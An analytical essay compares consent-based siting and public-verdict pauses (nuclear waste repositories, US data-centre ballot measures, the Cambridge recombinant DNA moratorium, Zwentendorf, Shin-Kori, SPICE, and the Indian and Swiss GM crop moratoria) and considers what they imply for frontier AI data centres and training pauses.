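Opposition has also continued. Environmental groups left the South Copeland partnership in July and wanted local elected representatives to dissociate themselves from it too (Cavanagh, *Cumbrian environmental groups quit GDF nuclear waste talks*, 2026). Their departure will make it harder for the partnership to claim to speak for the whole community. Meanwhile, a committee of MPs wants Britain to build more reactors and make faster progress on waste (nuclear-news, *MPs Call For UK To End Uncertainty With New Nuclear Roadmap*, 2026).

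### Canada takes 22 years

Canada held a national discussion before looking for a site. In 1998 an official panel found that deep disposal seemed technically safe, on balance, but lacked broad public support. A 2002 law then required the companies that produce nuclear waste to set up the Nuclear Waste Management Organization (NWMO), and gave it three years to compare deep disposal, storage at reactors and storage at one central site.

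About 18,000 people contributed to the NWMO's dialogue between 2002 and 2005. Of these, 462 were recruited to resemble the population and attended day-long sessions in 12 places. Many participants wanted their own generation to deal with the waste but also wanted later generations to be able to change course. None of the three options in the law quite allowed for both, so the NWMO proposed a fourth, Adaptive Phased Management. It would move the waste into a deep repository in stages, monitor it throughout, and keep it retrievable for a long period, with the option of a temporary central store. The government accepted the plan in 2007.

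The dialogue changed the plan before anyone discussed a location. France did the opposite with Cigéo, choosing deep disposal by law before the public debate began.

Canada's Nuclear Waste Management Organization (NWMO) invited communities to volunteer for a nuclear waste site in 2010, and 22 did. Over the next decade it narrowed them to two in Ontario: Ignace, a town of about 1,200 people in the north-west, and South Bruce, a farming municipality in the south. In Ignace, 77% of participants in a 2024 poll were in favour. South Bruce voted yes in a referendum by 78 votes out of more than 3,000. The NWMO also wanted the agreement of the First Nation (an Indigenous community with its own government) in whose territory each site lay. Wabigoon Lake Ojibway Nation, near Ignace, voted in November 2024 to go on to detailed study of the site. The NWMO chose the Ignace area later that month.

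Ignace's agreement is worth about C$170 million over about 80 years, or roughly C$140,000 per current resident. Critics call payments on this scale a bribe, particularly in a town that has lost its main employers. The NWMO can reply that the town would take on a burden for the whole country, and that asking it to do that unpaid would be worse. Both points seem partly right to me, since a payment can be fair and still be hard for a poor town to refuse.

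The agreement is also limited. Wabigoon Lake said that its vote allowed further study but did not approve the project, and it will carry out its own assessment. The site is outside Ignace's boundaries, about 40 kilometres from the town. Eagle Lake First Nation, which says the land is also in its territory, challenged the choice in court. Towns along the transport route had no vote. As in Cumbria, the hardest question was who had to agree. The NWMO still treats its method as a success, and its *Creating the future together* reports that the organization has started a dialogue about a second repository.

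### A jury rejects A$257 billion

South Australia tried to reach a decision in six months. In May 2016, a royal commission recommended that the state make a business of storing and burying other countries' spent nuclear fuel. The commission's consultants forecast A$257 billion in revenue and A$145 billion in costs over the life of the project.

The premier, Jay Weatherill, convened a citizens' jury of about 350 people, several times the size of most assemblies. Over six days in October and November, they considered under what circumstances, if any, the state should pursue the idea. This wording allowed them to reject the idea, and about two-thirds concluded that the state should not pursue it under any circumstances. They doubted the economic forecast, which relied heavily on one consulting firm, and did not trust the government to manage such a project. Many also objected that Aboriginal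 people had not consented.

The verdict did not bind Weatherill. He proposed a statewide referendum, but only if both main parties agreed, and the opposition refused. In 2017 he said the plan was dead. The jury probably contributed a lot to the plan's failure, because it made opposing the plan politically safe. But the plan also needed support from several future governments, so the opposition's refusal might have ended it even without the jury.

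Informed citizens don't always reject nuclear waste. Britain's 1999 consensus conference accepted burial, but its members were discussing waste the country already had. The South Australians could avoid the problem entirely by saying no.

### Why some searches succeed

| Place | Time | Who could refuse | Benefits | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Östhammar, Sweden | About 25 years from first study to council vote | The municipality | A share of 2 billion kronor | Agreed in 2020 |
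| Ignace, Canada | 14 years from invitation to choice | The town and the First Nation | C$170 million for the town | Agreed in 2024 |
| West Cumbria | Over four years | Boroughs and county | Promised, without a figure | Refused in 2013 |
| Lincolnshire | Three years in a partnership | The council | Over £2 million so far | Refused in 2025 |
| South Australia | Six months | Parliament, after advice from the jury | Forecast profits for the state | Rejected in 2016 |

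The successful searches took much longer, but this comparison is partly misleading because a refusal ends the search. If Lincolnshire's search had lasted 14 years, it might have ended in agreement or still in refusal. Even so, it seems unlikely that 350 people could settle in six days a question that Ignace spent over a decade on, especially if they distrusted the government from the start.

Local people have to believe that they can refuse, and Cumbria's leaders doubted that they could. In Sweden, the company gave strong evidence that it would accept a refusal by leaving Storuman and Malå after losing the votes there, years before it asked Östhammar to decide. NWS's quick exit from Lincolnshire should similarly reassure Cumbria, though it also leaves NWS with fewer alternatives if Cumbria refuses.

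Benefits do not guarantee agreement, since South Australia's were by far the largest on offer, though they were also uncertain and would have gone to the state treasury. In an unusual arrangement, Sweden's two finalists agreed in advance that the one SKB did not choose would get three-quarters of the money. Oskarshamn therefore had no reason to play down problems with its rock in order to win, and Östhammar could not easily be accused of selling its consent.

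A community can deal with a developer that has a stake in the outcome if someone else checks the developer's claims. Waste producers own the NWMO, SKB and the Finnish company Posiva. Posiva is building a repository at Onkalo with what Mid Copeland GDF Community Partnership's *What is a Geological Disposal Facility (GDF)?* calls "community support". South Australia's proposal, by contrast, came from a royal commission, which had no waste of its own to dispose of. The successful countries had a separate regulator, and in Sweden municipalities could also use public money to hire their own experts.

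Familiarity probably also helped. The Swedish and Finnish hosts already had nuclear power stations, and people who work in an industry tend to fear it less. Ignace has no reactor, but one exception is weak evidence against this explanation.

### Data centres lose 40 votes out of 41

People near a proposed data centre rarely get years of discussion and a right to withdraw from the process. They often learn of the project when the developer needs a permit, and local officials may have signed agreements to keep the company's name secret. Their only way to refuse may be to persuade the council or force a vote.

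In August 2025 the city of St. Charles, Missouri, banned new data centres for a year after residents objected to a secretive proposal. The same month, the council in Tucson, Arizona, voted unanimously against annexing the site of Project Blue, a large data centre project. Annexation would have given the project access to city water. Other councils across the United States have since paused new data centres too.

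In June 2026, voters in Monterey Park, California, approved a ban on data centres by 86% to 14%, which stopped at least one project that was nearly ready to build, according to California Planning & Development Report's *June 2, 2026 Ballot Measure Results* (2026). On 3 November, the side favouring limits won 40 of 41 local measures, according to Bonatesta's *Voters favored limiting data center development in 40 of 41 local ballot* (2026), written for the election site Ballotpedia.

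| Measure | Number | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Full ban | 5 | Approved |
| Partial ban, for example on large centres only | 12 | Approved |
| Six-month moratorium | 3 | Approved |
| Zoning rules, voter approval or financial guarantees | 5 | Approved |
| Non-binding statement of opposition | 2 | Approved |
| Non-binding statement of support | 7 | Defeated |
| Rezoning or other permission for data centres | 6 | Defeated |
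| Extra review of developments, in Harwood, North Dakota | 1 | Defeated |

Voters had also favoured limits in all six local measures earlier in the year. Clarksville, Arkansas, and Mandan, North Dakota, were due to vote in December.

Measures are most likely to reach the ballot where people are already angry, so these towns are not a random sample. But the opposition extends well beyond them. *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states* (Trapnell, 2026) cites an October poll in which 71% of Ohioans favoured a temporary ban on new data centres. Ohio had 21 of the 41 measures. *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost* (Ruddock, 2026) reports that several of Ohio's bans passed with about 70% of the vote or more.

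Two of the measures come close to consent-based siting. Grove City, Ohio, will require voters' approval for any development that covers over 50 acres, draws over 20 megawatts or needs over 500,000 gallons of water a day, according to Bonatesta. Janesville, Wisconsin, will require voters' approval for one site if the project costs more than $450 million. Developers in both cities will have to offer terms that residents accept, whereas a full ban leaves nothing to negotiate. A measure in Perry, Ohio, instead requires developers who want certain tax breaks to give the community financial guarantees.

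### Britain drops an early consultation

While American towns were gaining new powers to refuse, Britain stopped requiring developers of major infrastructure in England to consult local people before applying for permission. Murray (2026), in *UK Government scraps public consultation on data centres and major infrastructure projects*, reports that the requirement ended on 24 July 2026 for large data centres, as well as wind farms, reservoirs and nuclear plants. Developers will instead get earlier technical advice from the Planning Inspectorate. The government says the change could save up to 12 months.

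The headline is slightly overstated, since developers may still consult voluntarily and residents can comment once an application is submitted. But by then the developer has chosen the site and finished most of the design. Fergus Charlton, a planning lawyer, told Murray that the change would leave people with "embedded resentment". Early discussion can also expose weak claims. Oliver Hayes, a campaigner, told MPs that the promoters of a £10 billion data centre at Blyth, in Northumberland, had promised 4,000 jobs and then admitted the real figure was 100.

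The 12 months saved by dropping compulsory consultation may not be worth it if angry residents go to court or elect a council that opposes the next project, though the new law also limits legal challenges. A nuclear waste repository in England also counts as major infrastructure, so the law drops the same requirement for it, but the repository must still pass a test of public support that no data centre faces.

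### What a town's refusal can do to frontier AI

A local veto can keep a facility out of an area, but it does not determine whether the technology goes ahead. Lincolnshire's withdrawal did not reduce the amount of nuclear waste or stop anyone from planning new reactors. Refusing a data centre is even less likely to stop the activity behind it, because an AI company can build in many more places. A repository needs suitable rock in the country that produced the waste, while a centre for training models needs land, electricity and cooling, and can be on a different continent from its users.

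A developer may not have to move a project after a city refuses it. When Tucson refused to annex the site of a proposed data centre called Project Blue, the company behind it kept the same location, outside the city limits, and redesigned the centre to use air cooling instead of city water. State regulators approved its electricity supply agreement that December. The refusal greatly reduced the centre's water use, which had been one of the main objections, but did not stop the project.

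Suppose 200 towns have enough land and power for a large training centre, and a company needs five. If 95% of the towns refuse, ten remain, and the company can still build everything it planned. It may have to pay more or wait longer. It may also build in the towns that most need the money or have the weakest rules. Refusals limit how many centres get built only when nearly every town refuses, or when suitable sites are already scarce because the electricity grid is full.

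Trapnell lists voters' worries as water, electricity, land, noise and pressure on local utilities, so the November votes also don't show what people think of frontier AI. Someone who uses a chatbot every day can share all these worries, and a person who fears advanced AI may not mind a data centre that runs a bank's accounts. The bans also don't affect existing centres, of which Ohio has more than 200. A company that cannot build a new centre can use more of its existing capacity for training, or get more out of the same chips.

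State governments could do more than local ones, because a developer cannot avoid a state's rules by moving to the next county. The incoming governors of Georgia and Maine have called for a pause on new data centres. During the campaign, the incoming governor of Texas called for a moratorium until legislators could pass restrictions. Ruddock describes Georgia as an epicentre of new construction, so a pause there would disrupt companies' plans far more than one in a small town. But other states and countries would still compete for the projects.

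## Short pauses that ended in a public verdict

A few authorities have asked the public whether a disputed project should go on at all, a question that a town does not settle by refusing a data centre. They paused the project for some months, with an exit condition, meaning a date, finding or decision that would end the pause.

| Project | Who could stop it | Length of the pause | Exit condition | Outcome |
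|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gene research in Cambridge, Massachusetts, 1976–77 | City council | Seven months | A date, after a report from residents | Allowed, with extra safeguards |
| Zwentendorf nuclear plant, Austria, 1978 | Parliament | Four months | A referendum | Never opened |
| SPICE balloon test, Britain, 2011–12 | Research funder | Seven months | Enough public consultation, with no date | Cancelled |
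| Shin-Kori 5 and 6 reactors, South Korea, 2017 | Government, through a state-run company | Three months | A vote by 471 citizens | Building resumed |

### Biologists pause their own research

In the early 1970s biologists learned to splice genes from one organism into another, usually a bacterium that would copy them. With this technique, called recombinant DNA, a modified microbe could escape and make people ill. In 1974 many molecular biologists agreed to put off some of the experiments that looked most dangerous. Nobody could force them to, and they ended the pause themselves in February 1975, at a meeting at the Asilomar conference centre in California.

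The meeting's organising committee, as listed by the National Research Council, consisted of scientists. Scheffler (2025) points out in *Asilomar Goes Underground* that participants discussed how the research should proceed rather than whether it should. Journalists and lawyers attended, but the resulting plan gave no role to the communities around the laboratories. Science for the People, a left-wing group of scientists, had sent the participants an open letter asking for public participation. After the meeting, the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds much of America's biomedical research, wrote guidelines based largely on the Asilomar discussions. The guidelines graded laboratories from P1 to P4 by how well they contained microbes, and reserved the riskier experiments for the higher grades.

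A pause of this kind can start quickly, and the people who run it know which experiments to worry about. But those who want to resume the work also decide when it is safe enough, as OpenAI did when it paused some of its own training in 2026. The NIH released its guidelines on 23 June 1976, and on the same day a city council held a hearing that reopened the argument the biologists had settled.

### A city council stops work at Harvard and MIT

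Harvard wanted to build a P3 laboratory, with controlled access and low air pressure to stop microbes drifting out. It used a newspaper's classified advertisements to announce a public meeting about the building work, without mentioning recombinant DNA. Some Harvard biologists thought the laboratory unsafe and invited a city councillor to observe the university's internal debate. A local weekly ran a cover story, and the mayor, Alfred Vellucci, who had been picking fights with Harvard for years, called hearings. According to *A Controversy On Tape*, the biologists James Watson and Paul Berg wrote to him because they feared a complete ban.

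*From Controversy to Cure* recounts that Vellucci hoped for a two-year moratorium, but on 7 July the council voted five to four for three months. Science for the People's *Current Opinion* (1976) complained at the time that the moratorium covered only experiments needing P3 or P4 laboratories, and that lower-level work continued at both Harvard and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). Some histories nonetheless describe it as a halt to all recombinant DNA work in the city. The group wanted a much wider national moratorium until the country had democratic procedures for such decisions, a new assessment of the risks, and alternative techniques, which could have taken decades.

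Massachusetts law gave the council unusually direct power to act, because it allowed cities to prevent anything that might injure public health. The council applied that power to a subject that people had until then treated as national research policy.

Cambridge also created a review board of residents. A letter from the City of Cambridge (1976) explains how the city manager, James Sullivan, chose the members. He rejected a mixture of supporters, opponents and neutral citizens because he expected the two camps to spend their time lobbying the neutral members. He also rejected a panel of biologists because the dispute had begun among biologists and he expected few of them to have an open mind. His choices included a nurse, a structural engineer, a former mayor, a nun who worked at a hospital and an infectious disease doctor. The members were not selected at random, and one of them, the Tufts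 University academic Sheldon Krimsky, had ties to Science for the People.

The board met twice a week for four months and worked like a jury, questioning experts on both sides, according to Cambridge Day. It required proof "beyond all reasonable doubt" that the research was safe for the city, a standard that favoured the critics. Even so, in January 1977 it recommended that P3 research go ahead with safeguards beyond the NIH's. Dalton's *DNA, Eventually*, an article in Harvard's student newspaper, reported that George Wald, a leading opponent of the research, and Matthew Meselson, a leading supporter, both admired the board's work.

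The council had already extended the moratorium by three months. Vellucci asked for another 90 days and got 30. On 7 February his proposal for a total ban failed, and the council adopted the board's recommendations by nine votes to none. In *City Council Approves DNA Research*, Dalton quotes a councillor who doubted a ban would have worked, since scientists would carry on "in their basements in Belmont", a nearby town.

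The City of Cambridge's *Ordinance for the Use of Recombinant DNA Molecule Technology* (1977) banned the most dangerous class of experiment and required researchers doing P3 experiments to use a weakened strain of bacteria that rarely survives outside a laboratory. Institutions had to train their staff, investigate unusual illnesses among them and, as far as technology allowed, check whether the modified bacteria were living in staff members' intestines. Each university's safety committee had to include a community member. Violators faced fines of $200 a day, and the health commissioner could close their laboratories.

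The pause itself disrupted little research. Harvard's new laboratory would not have been ready before May 1977, so the delay mainly affected MIT, which had P3 laboratories ready. The rules that followed were a greater burden. David Baltimore, a Nobel laureate at MIT, complained that they forbade experiments the NIH allowed, and Walter Gilbert of Harvard took some of his gene cloning to a British government laboratory because he feared delays at home.

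Cambridge later became the centre of the world's densest cluster of biotechnology companies. When Gilbert's company, Biogen, looked for an American site in 1980, one of its executives preferred Cambridge partly because "the battle" had already taken place there. Another company, the Genetics Institute, tried neighbouring Somerville, which had no rules. About 200 worried residents attended a meeting, the city would not issue a permit, and the company eventually settled in Cambridge.

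Scheffler argues that predictable local rules helped the industry grow by reassuring residents and the banks that lent money for laboratories. That seems right but incomplete. The universities were the main attraction, and Genentech prospered in California after choosing a city where it expected less regulation. It is safer to conclude that seven months of delay and a strict ordinance did not drive the industry away.

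### Austria votes on a finished power station

By 1978 Austria's first nuclear power station, at Zwentendorf, about 35 kilometres west of Vienna, was ready to start. The governing Social Democrats supported it. The opposition People's Party had withdrawn its support the year before, after a long campaign of marches, meetings and letters to newspapers. The House of Austrian History's *Preventing the Nuclear Power Plant* credits the Social Democrats' youth organisation with proposing a referendum. The question was whether a law of 7 July 1978 allowing the plant to operate should take effect.

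On 5 November, 50.47% of voters said no on a turnout of 64%. The margin was about 30,000 votes, and Surf Wiki lists nearly 76,000 invalid ballots. The result surprised Austria's politicians, according to *The Austrian nuclear power referendum and its influence* (1980), a paper from the polling company GfK.

It is hard to know how much of the vote was about nuclear power. The chancellor, Bruno Kreisky, had hinted that he might resign if he lost, and the House of Austrian History notes that this made People's Party members campaign harder against the plant. Some people who had no objection to Zwentendorf may therefore have voted against it to get rid of Kreisky, who stayed in office anyway. The margin was small enough that these voters could have decided the outcome.

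Parliament banned nuclear power stations that December, but Kreisky and the next government both explored ways to open the plant. Its owners did not agree to close the company until March 1985. *After the referendum*, a page on the plant's website, puts the total cost at 14 billion schillings, or about €1 billion. The Chernobyl accident in 1986 ended any realistic hope of reviving nuclear power in Austria.

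Most of that money had been spent before anyone voted. In Cambridge, by contrast, the council acted before Harvard had finished its laboratory. A pause of a few months costs roughly the same at any stage, but rejecting the project afterwards costs far more if it is already complete.

### South Korea asks 471 citizens about two reactors

In his 2017 election campaign, South Korea's President Moon Jae-in promised to cancel two reactors, Shin-Kori 5 and 6, near the city of Ulsan. The Diplomat's *South Korea's Nuclear Energy Debate* (2017) reports that they were 28.8% complete and had cost about $1.4 billion when he took office. He chose to ask the public first and promised to accept the verdict, although it would formally be a recommendation.

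Korea Hydro & Nuclear Power, the state-run company building the reactors, stopped work in July for three months. It expected to spend about 100 billion won ($88 million) looking after the site and equipment, according to World Nuclear News' *Citizens recommend completion of Korean units*. That is about 6% of what the project had already cost. The pause prevented further construction from settling the question while citizens deliberated.

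According to Participedia, an online collection of case studies, a government-appointed committee surveyed about 20,000 people by phone and found 5,981 willing to take part. It drew 500 of them by lottery, with quotas for sex, age and opinion on the reactors. Of these, 478 came to an introductory session and 471 stayed to the end.

The committee surveyed opinion four times: in the phone interviews, at the introductory session in September, and at the start and end of a three-day meeting in October. Before that meeting, participants received a 70-page booklet with a chapter written by each side. The case for construction came first in half the copies. Participants also watched online lectures and could send questions to experts. At the meeting, each side gave presentations, participants discussed them in groups of nine or ten, and every group asked each side one question.

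An ordinary poll just before the verdict made a narrow result seem likely, with 43.8% wanting to abandon the reactors and 43.2% wanting to finish them. The Korea Post reported that if the final survey fell within the margin of error, the committee would probably consider the earlier surveys too and describe public opinion instead of declaring a winner. Austria had no such provision for a close result. In the final survey, 59.5% voted to resume building and 40.5% to stop, a gap far outside the margin of error of about 3.6 points.

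Undecided people produced much of the shift. Kim, Lee and Ngumo (2019), in *Analysis of the results of Participatory Surveys for Public Deliberation*, count about 130 undecided participants before the three-day meeting and about 13 after it, and found that they mostly moved towards resuming construction. The committee's chairman said that many people in their 20s and 30s had changed their minds, according to Jung (2017). Outside news is unlikely to explain the shift, because national opinion remained evenly split. *Deliberative Effect and Opinion Changes* found that small-group discussion particularly influenced whether people switched. Televised debates tended to help opponents of construction, while the experts' debates helped supporters. A different mix of the two kinds of debate might have narrowed the gap.

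### Two answers that fit together

In the final survey, 53.2% of the same participants favoured reducing nuclear power in the long run, 35.5% favoured keeping it at the same level and 9.7% favoured expanding it. Isozaki (2018), in *Policy Shift of Energy Policy and the 'Public Opinion' in South Korea*, infers that participants wanted to move away from nuclear power but thought other sources could not replace it yet.

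The Dissolve's *Nuclear twins born out of a wrong question*, an essay by a Korean journalist who opposed the reactors, is less charitable. It suggests that putting both questions in the survey encouraged people to choose a comfortable middle course. It also accuses the nuclear industry of exploiting the sunk-cost fallacy, the mistake of continuing with something because of money already spent. The second charge is only partly fair. The $1.4 billion was not in itself a reason to continue, but it had paid for nearly 30% of the two reactors, so finishing them would cost less than building the same capacity from scratch. Someone could reasonably support finishing these two and starting no others.

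Participants complained that an hour was too short for nine or ten people to talk, especially when they also had to agree on a question. Critics thought the process gave too little weight to the views of the nearly 4 million people who lived within 30 kilometres of the plant. Some commentators said that halting construction before the consultation put pressure on participants to reject the reactors. The Korean Nuclear Society (2017), which wanted the reactors finished, said that it had objected to 19 items in its opponents' chapter of the booklet and that 12 of them went to participants without a correction or a note. Participants still voted clearly for the reactors, so any advantage the halt and the booklet gave the opponents was too small to change the result.

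Moon accepted the result two days after the committee announced it and asked his supporters to do the same (his statement is in World Nuclear News' *South Korean president accepts public decision*). Construction resumed, and he kept his policy of approving no new reactors. Some anti-nuclear groups objected, but many said they would respect the decision.

Moon's promise to accept the result may have improved the discussion as well as the outcome. *Credible Empowerment and Deliberative Participation* (Shin and Lee, 2021) compares two Korean exercises on nuclear energy and argues that deliberation works better when participants expect the government to accept their decision. *공론화위원회 발전방안 연구* (Ju, Lee and Park, 2019), a Korean evaluation of public deliberation committees, contrasts Shin-Kori with a similar exercise on university entrance in 2018, whose result did not become policy. It also reports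 the complaint that governments use these committees to avoid responsibility. Moon was open to that charge because he had won an election on a promise to cancel the reactors.

South Korea built the reactors, now called Saewool 3 and 4, but the verdict's preference for less nuclear power did not last as policy. Asia Economy's *Ministry Releases Results of Nationwide Public Opinion Survey* reported in January 2026 that 70% of South Koreans wanted planned new reactors to go ahead, and that the government was expected to proceed with two. A government can carry out a verdict on one project before the next election, but the direction of policy depends on later governments and later public opinion.

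### Britain's balloon test waits for a consultation

British researchers planned a small outdoor test for October 2011 as part of SPICE, a project on geoengineering, which means deliberately altering the climate. One proposal is to cool the planet by spraying particles into the upper atmosphere to reflect sunlight. The team would pump water up a kilometre-long hose attached to a balloon. The Conversation's *Geoengineering trial cancelled* explains that the measurements would have helped engineers design a balloon that could release particles from 20 kilometres up.

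The Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council, which paid for the project, had set a "stage gate", a checkpoint that the team had to pass before the test. According to a statement published by the Science Media Centre, passing it required sufficient public consultation. The team postponed the test until spring 2012 to allow more engagement, then cancelled it that May without having passed the stage gate.

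The project's leader, Matthew Watson, gave two main reasons for cancelling the trial. There were no agreed rules for such experiments, so he considered even a harmless one premature. Two people connected with the project had also applied for a patent on the delivery system before SPICE began, although the partners had agreed not to profit from their results. Hugh Hunt, a team member, said more plainly in Physics World's *Geoengineering balloon trial cancelled* that the funder had taken a very long time and "we've had enough of waiting".

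The public had some interest in the subject. Britain's first public dialogue on geoengineering, in 2010, brought together about 30 people in each of several places, according to *Deliberating Stratospheric Aerosols for Climate Geoengineering and the SPICE Project* (Pidgeon, Parkhill and colleagues, 2013). Pidgeon and his colleagues held discussions on the balloon test itself. But no group of citizens was asked to say yes or no by a set date, so the researchers could consult indefinitely without knowing whether they had done enough.

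The Reluctant Geoengineer (2011), a blog by the project's leader, quotes lessons that Phil Macnaghten and Richard Owen, who were both involved in the stage gate, had drawn before the cancellation. They thought the rules should have been in place before the project began, and that nobody should have announced a test date until the team had met the conditions. The early announcement made every later delay look like a failure.

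### What a verdict requires

All four pauses applied to something specific: a class of experiment in one city, a power station, two reactors and a balloon. In each case, an authority could stop it through health law, legislation, ownership or control of the money. A yes-or-no answer therefore had a clear meaning, and the authority could act on it without first negotiating with dozens of companies or governments.

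The deadlines were less strict than they appear. Cambridge's council extended its moratorium twice, but set a new date each time. SPICE had a condition but no deadline, and was the only one of the four to end without a public verdict. The patent might have stopped the test anyway, so SPICE alone is weak evidence that deadlines help produce a verdict. The moratoria on GM crops that lasted years beyond the original debate are better evidence.

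Two of the four pauses ended in permission, so agreeing to a public pause does not mean agreeing to a ban. Watson and Berg had feared a bad outcome in Cambridge, but the residents let the research continue. Four cases are too few to estimate the odds for the next one. In both cases that ended in permission, however, the people deciding had studied the subject for weeks and could attach conditions. Cambridge's board wrote its own safeguards, and the Korean participants asked for stronger safety measures and more investment in renewable energy. By contrast, the Austrian ballot gave voters no way to accept Zwentendorf on the condition of better safeguards.

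A specific project can also raise a much larger question. Cambridge's board considered only the risks to the city and excluded the "philosophical issues" of genetic engineering. That made its task manageable but left out what some critics cared about most. People who discussed SPICE would not separate its harmless test, pumping water up a hose, from the question of whether anyone should cool the planet.

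Asking the public for a verdict on one company's next large training run would raise the same difficulty. The run would be about as clearly defined as a reactor, but many participants would want to discuss where more capable AI is heading.

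## Moratoria that outlasted the debate that produced them

India, Switzerland and New Zealand all paused GM crops after asking the public about them. New Zealand's moratorium ended in 2003, on the date set in law. Switzerland's also had an end date, but parliament has postponed it five times. India's moratorium never had an end date.

### India's minister overrules the regulator

Brinjal is the Indian name for aubergine. Farmers spray it heavily against its main pest, a caterpillar that bores into the shoots and fruit. Bt brinjal contains a gene from a soil bacterium that makes the plant poisonous to the caterpillar. It was developed by Mahyco, an Indian seed company then 26% owned by the American firm Monsanto. In October 2009, India's regulator, the Genetic Engineering Approval Committee, recommended its release, but thought the policy implications were so large that the government should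 make the final decision. That decision fell to the environment minister, Jairam Ramesh.

Ramesh published the expert report behind the recommendation and asked for comments. Almost 8,000 people then attended seven public meetings between 13 January and 6 February 2010, according to Outlook India's *Decision On Commercialisation Of Bt-Brinjal*, which reproduces his decision. Two of the cities were in the states that grew half of India's brinjal, and two were in regions where farmers already planted Bt cotton. As in the GM Nation? debate, the audiences selected themselves. Ramesh wrote that public sentiment was negative but cited no survey of the wider public.

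India's environment minister, Jairam Ramesh, imposed a moratorium on Bt brinjal, a genetically modified eggplant, on 9 February 2010, three days after the last public meeting. Some of his reasons concerned safety. The developers had run the safety tests themselves, and P. M. Bhargava, a biologist whom the Supreme Court had nominated to the regulator, said they had left out eight essential ones. Brinjal also originated in India, and pollen from the modified crop could reach local varieties.

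Other reasons were political and economic. Agriculture is a state responsibility in India, and every state government that wrote to Ramesh urged caution. Kerala wanted a national moratorium on GM crops for at least 50 years. Ramesh thought that people's view of Monsanto had heavily influenced their view of the crop, and he regretted that India had no large public programme to compete with the company. He also saw no urgency, partly because he believed Bt brinjal would be the first GM vegetable in the world, although American farmers had been growing GM squash since the 1990s.

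India's agricultural research council and biotechnology department both supported the crop. Rao, a scientist at an Indian foundation for biotechnology education, reviewed the decision and found it biased and lacking in scientific reasoning. But the demand for independent tests was reasonable, and the head of India's medical research council had told Ramesh that further tests were needed.

The decision's weakness was its exit condition. The moratorium on Bt brinjal would last until independent studies established the crop's long-term safety "to the satisfaction of both the public and professionals". Ramesh added that it would continue for "as long as it is needed to establish public trust and confidence". He refused to give a time-frame for the studies, according to Business Standard's *Jairam puts Bt brinjal on hold*. The condition left unclear which studies would be enough, how satisfied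 the public had to be, and who would measure its satisfaction.

M. S. Swaminathan, India's most eminent agricultural scientist, had proposed a more precise condition in a letter to Ramesh. Before any decision, the national gene bank would collect and conserve existing brinjal varieties during 2010, and two national institutes would study the health effects of eating Bt brinjal over a long period. Ramesh printed the letter in full but left the regulator to work out which tests to run.

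### Why India's pause continued

Ramesh later repeated his exit condition to the Parliament of India and said that the regulator had examined the documents from the meetings. *India says no for now to first GM vegetable* reported that he also saw the moratorium as a chance to create an independent regulator that could do its own safety testing. A government bill to create one lapsed in 2014. Meanwhile, field trials came to need the consent of state governments, so states that opposed the crop could block some of the research that might have ended the moratorium. In 2020 the regulator cleared trials of two publicly developed Bt brinjal varieties, subject to the states' consent. The crop had still not legally reached Indian farmers by the mid-2020s.

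Bangladesh made the opposite decision and approved four varieties in October 2013. Twenty farmers received the first seedlings in January 2014. The plants contained Mahyco's gene, but a public institute had bred them and farmers could save the seed. Within about five years, tens of thousands of farmers were growing the crop. A randomised trial by the International Food Policy Research Institute found that it increased yields and reduced spraying.

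That evidence, from a neighbouring country with similar farms, did not end India's moratorium. Opponents could fairly object that the trial had not measured long-term health effects or the risk to India's own varieties. But supporters had no list of required studies, so they could not tell what evidence was still missing.

### A five-year Swiss ban that will last 25 years

Swiss campaigners can force a national vote on changing the constitution if they collect 100,000 signatures. In November 2005, 55.7% of voters and all 26 cantons backed a five-year ban on growing GM crops, on a turnout of 42%, as Stephens reported for Swissinfo. The government and parliament had both recommended voting no, partly because they feared the ban would harm biotechnology research (Times Higher Education, 2005). Farmers' organisations wanted the ban because they expected a "GMO-free" label to help them sell Swiss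 produce, according to a spokesman for the winning campaign quoted in The Moscow Times' *Switzerland Bans GMO Farming*.

The ban still allowed field trials and imports of approved GM food and animal feed. The government had also asked for a research programme, NRP 59, on the benefits and risks of GM plants. It ran from 2007 to 2011 and cost 12 million francs, according to the Swiss National Science Foundation's *Benefits and Risks of the Deliberate Release of Genetically Modified Plants*. The Swiss Federal Ethics Committee on Non-Human Biotechnology noted that most of that money went on trials of GM wheat.

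The programme reported in August 2012 that GM plants did not harm health or the environment. Its health finding relied on a review of more than 1,000 existing studies, which Greenpeace criticised as too short to detect long-term effects. The programme also found that GM and conventional farms could exist side by side at low cost, though GM crops would bring Swiss farmers only modest profits.

The findings came too late to influence many politicians. TagesWoche's *Scientists' findings don't satisfy politicians* reports that 121 of the 200 members of the lower house had already backed a motion to extend the ban until 2017, which a farmer in parliament had proposed that February. In Swissinfo's *Farmers say Switzerland isn't ready for GM plants*, Bernard Nicod of the Swiss Farmers' Association said that most consumers did not want the crops and that farmers would come to depend on one or two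 multinationals for their seed. He also complained that the programme had ignored the cost of keeping GM and non-GM crops apart, but he seems to have been wrong, because the programme's report estimated that cost. Wheat trials could not have settled his worry about who would own the seed.

Parliament has now extended the ban five times, for changing reasons.

| Decided | New end date | Main reason |
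|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 2013 | Time to develop the science |
| 2012–13 | 2017 | Public rejection, and "GMO-free" as a mark of quality |
| 2017 | 2021 | More time and debate |
| 2021–22 | 2025 | Time to draft rules for gene-edited plants |
| 2025 | 2030 | Time to finish those rules |

The first reason comes from the Swiss government's *GMO-free agriculture*, and the second from its later message reviewing the moratorium's history. The research programme could help with the first but not the second. In 2016 the cabinet proposed ending the moratorium by creating zones where farmers could grow GM crops in future. According to Swissinfo's *Parliament backs extension of GMO moratorium* (2017), parliament rejected the zones the following year, and the Senate also rejected extending the moratorium to 2025.

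According to the Swiss Federal Office for the Environment's *Legal bases and requirements*, the government would draft rules for GM farming if consumers became more willing to accept the crops and farmers showed real interest. This was an informal condition for ending the moratorium. But farmers had little reason to be interested in crops that consumers did not want, and consumers could not get used to Swiss GM crops while nobody could grow them.

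The moratorium had begun with a national vote. Parliament had told the government to produce a draft law on gene-edited plants by mid-2024, but the government missed that deadline, partly because it wanted to see what the EU would do. A parliamentary committee, the Kommission für Wissenschaft, Bildung und Kultur des Nationalrates, then proposed a two-year extension in *Verlängerung des bestehenden Gentechnik-Moratoriums* (2024). The committee decided not to hold a consultation on the proposal because it already knew the interested parties' positions and expected to learn nothing new.

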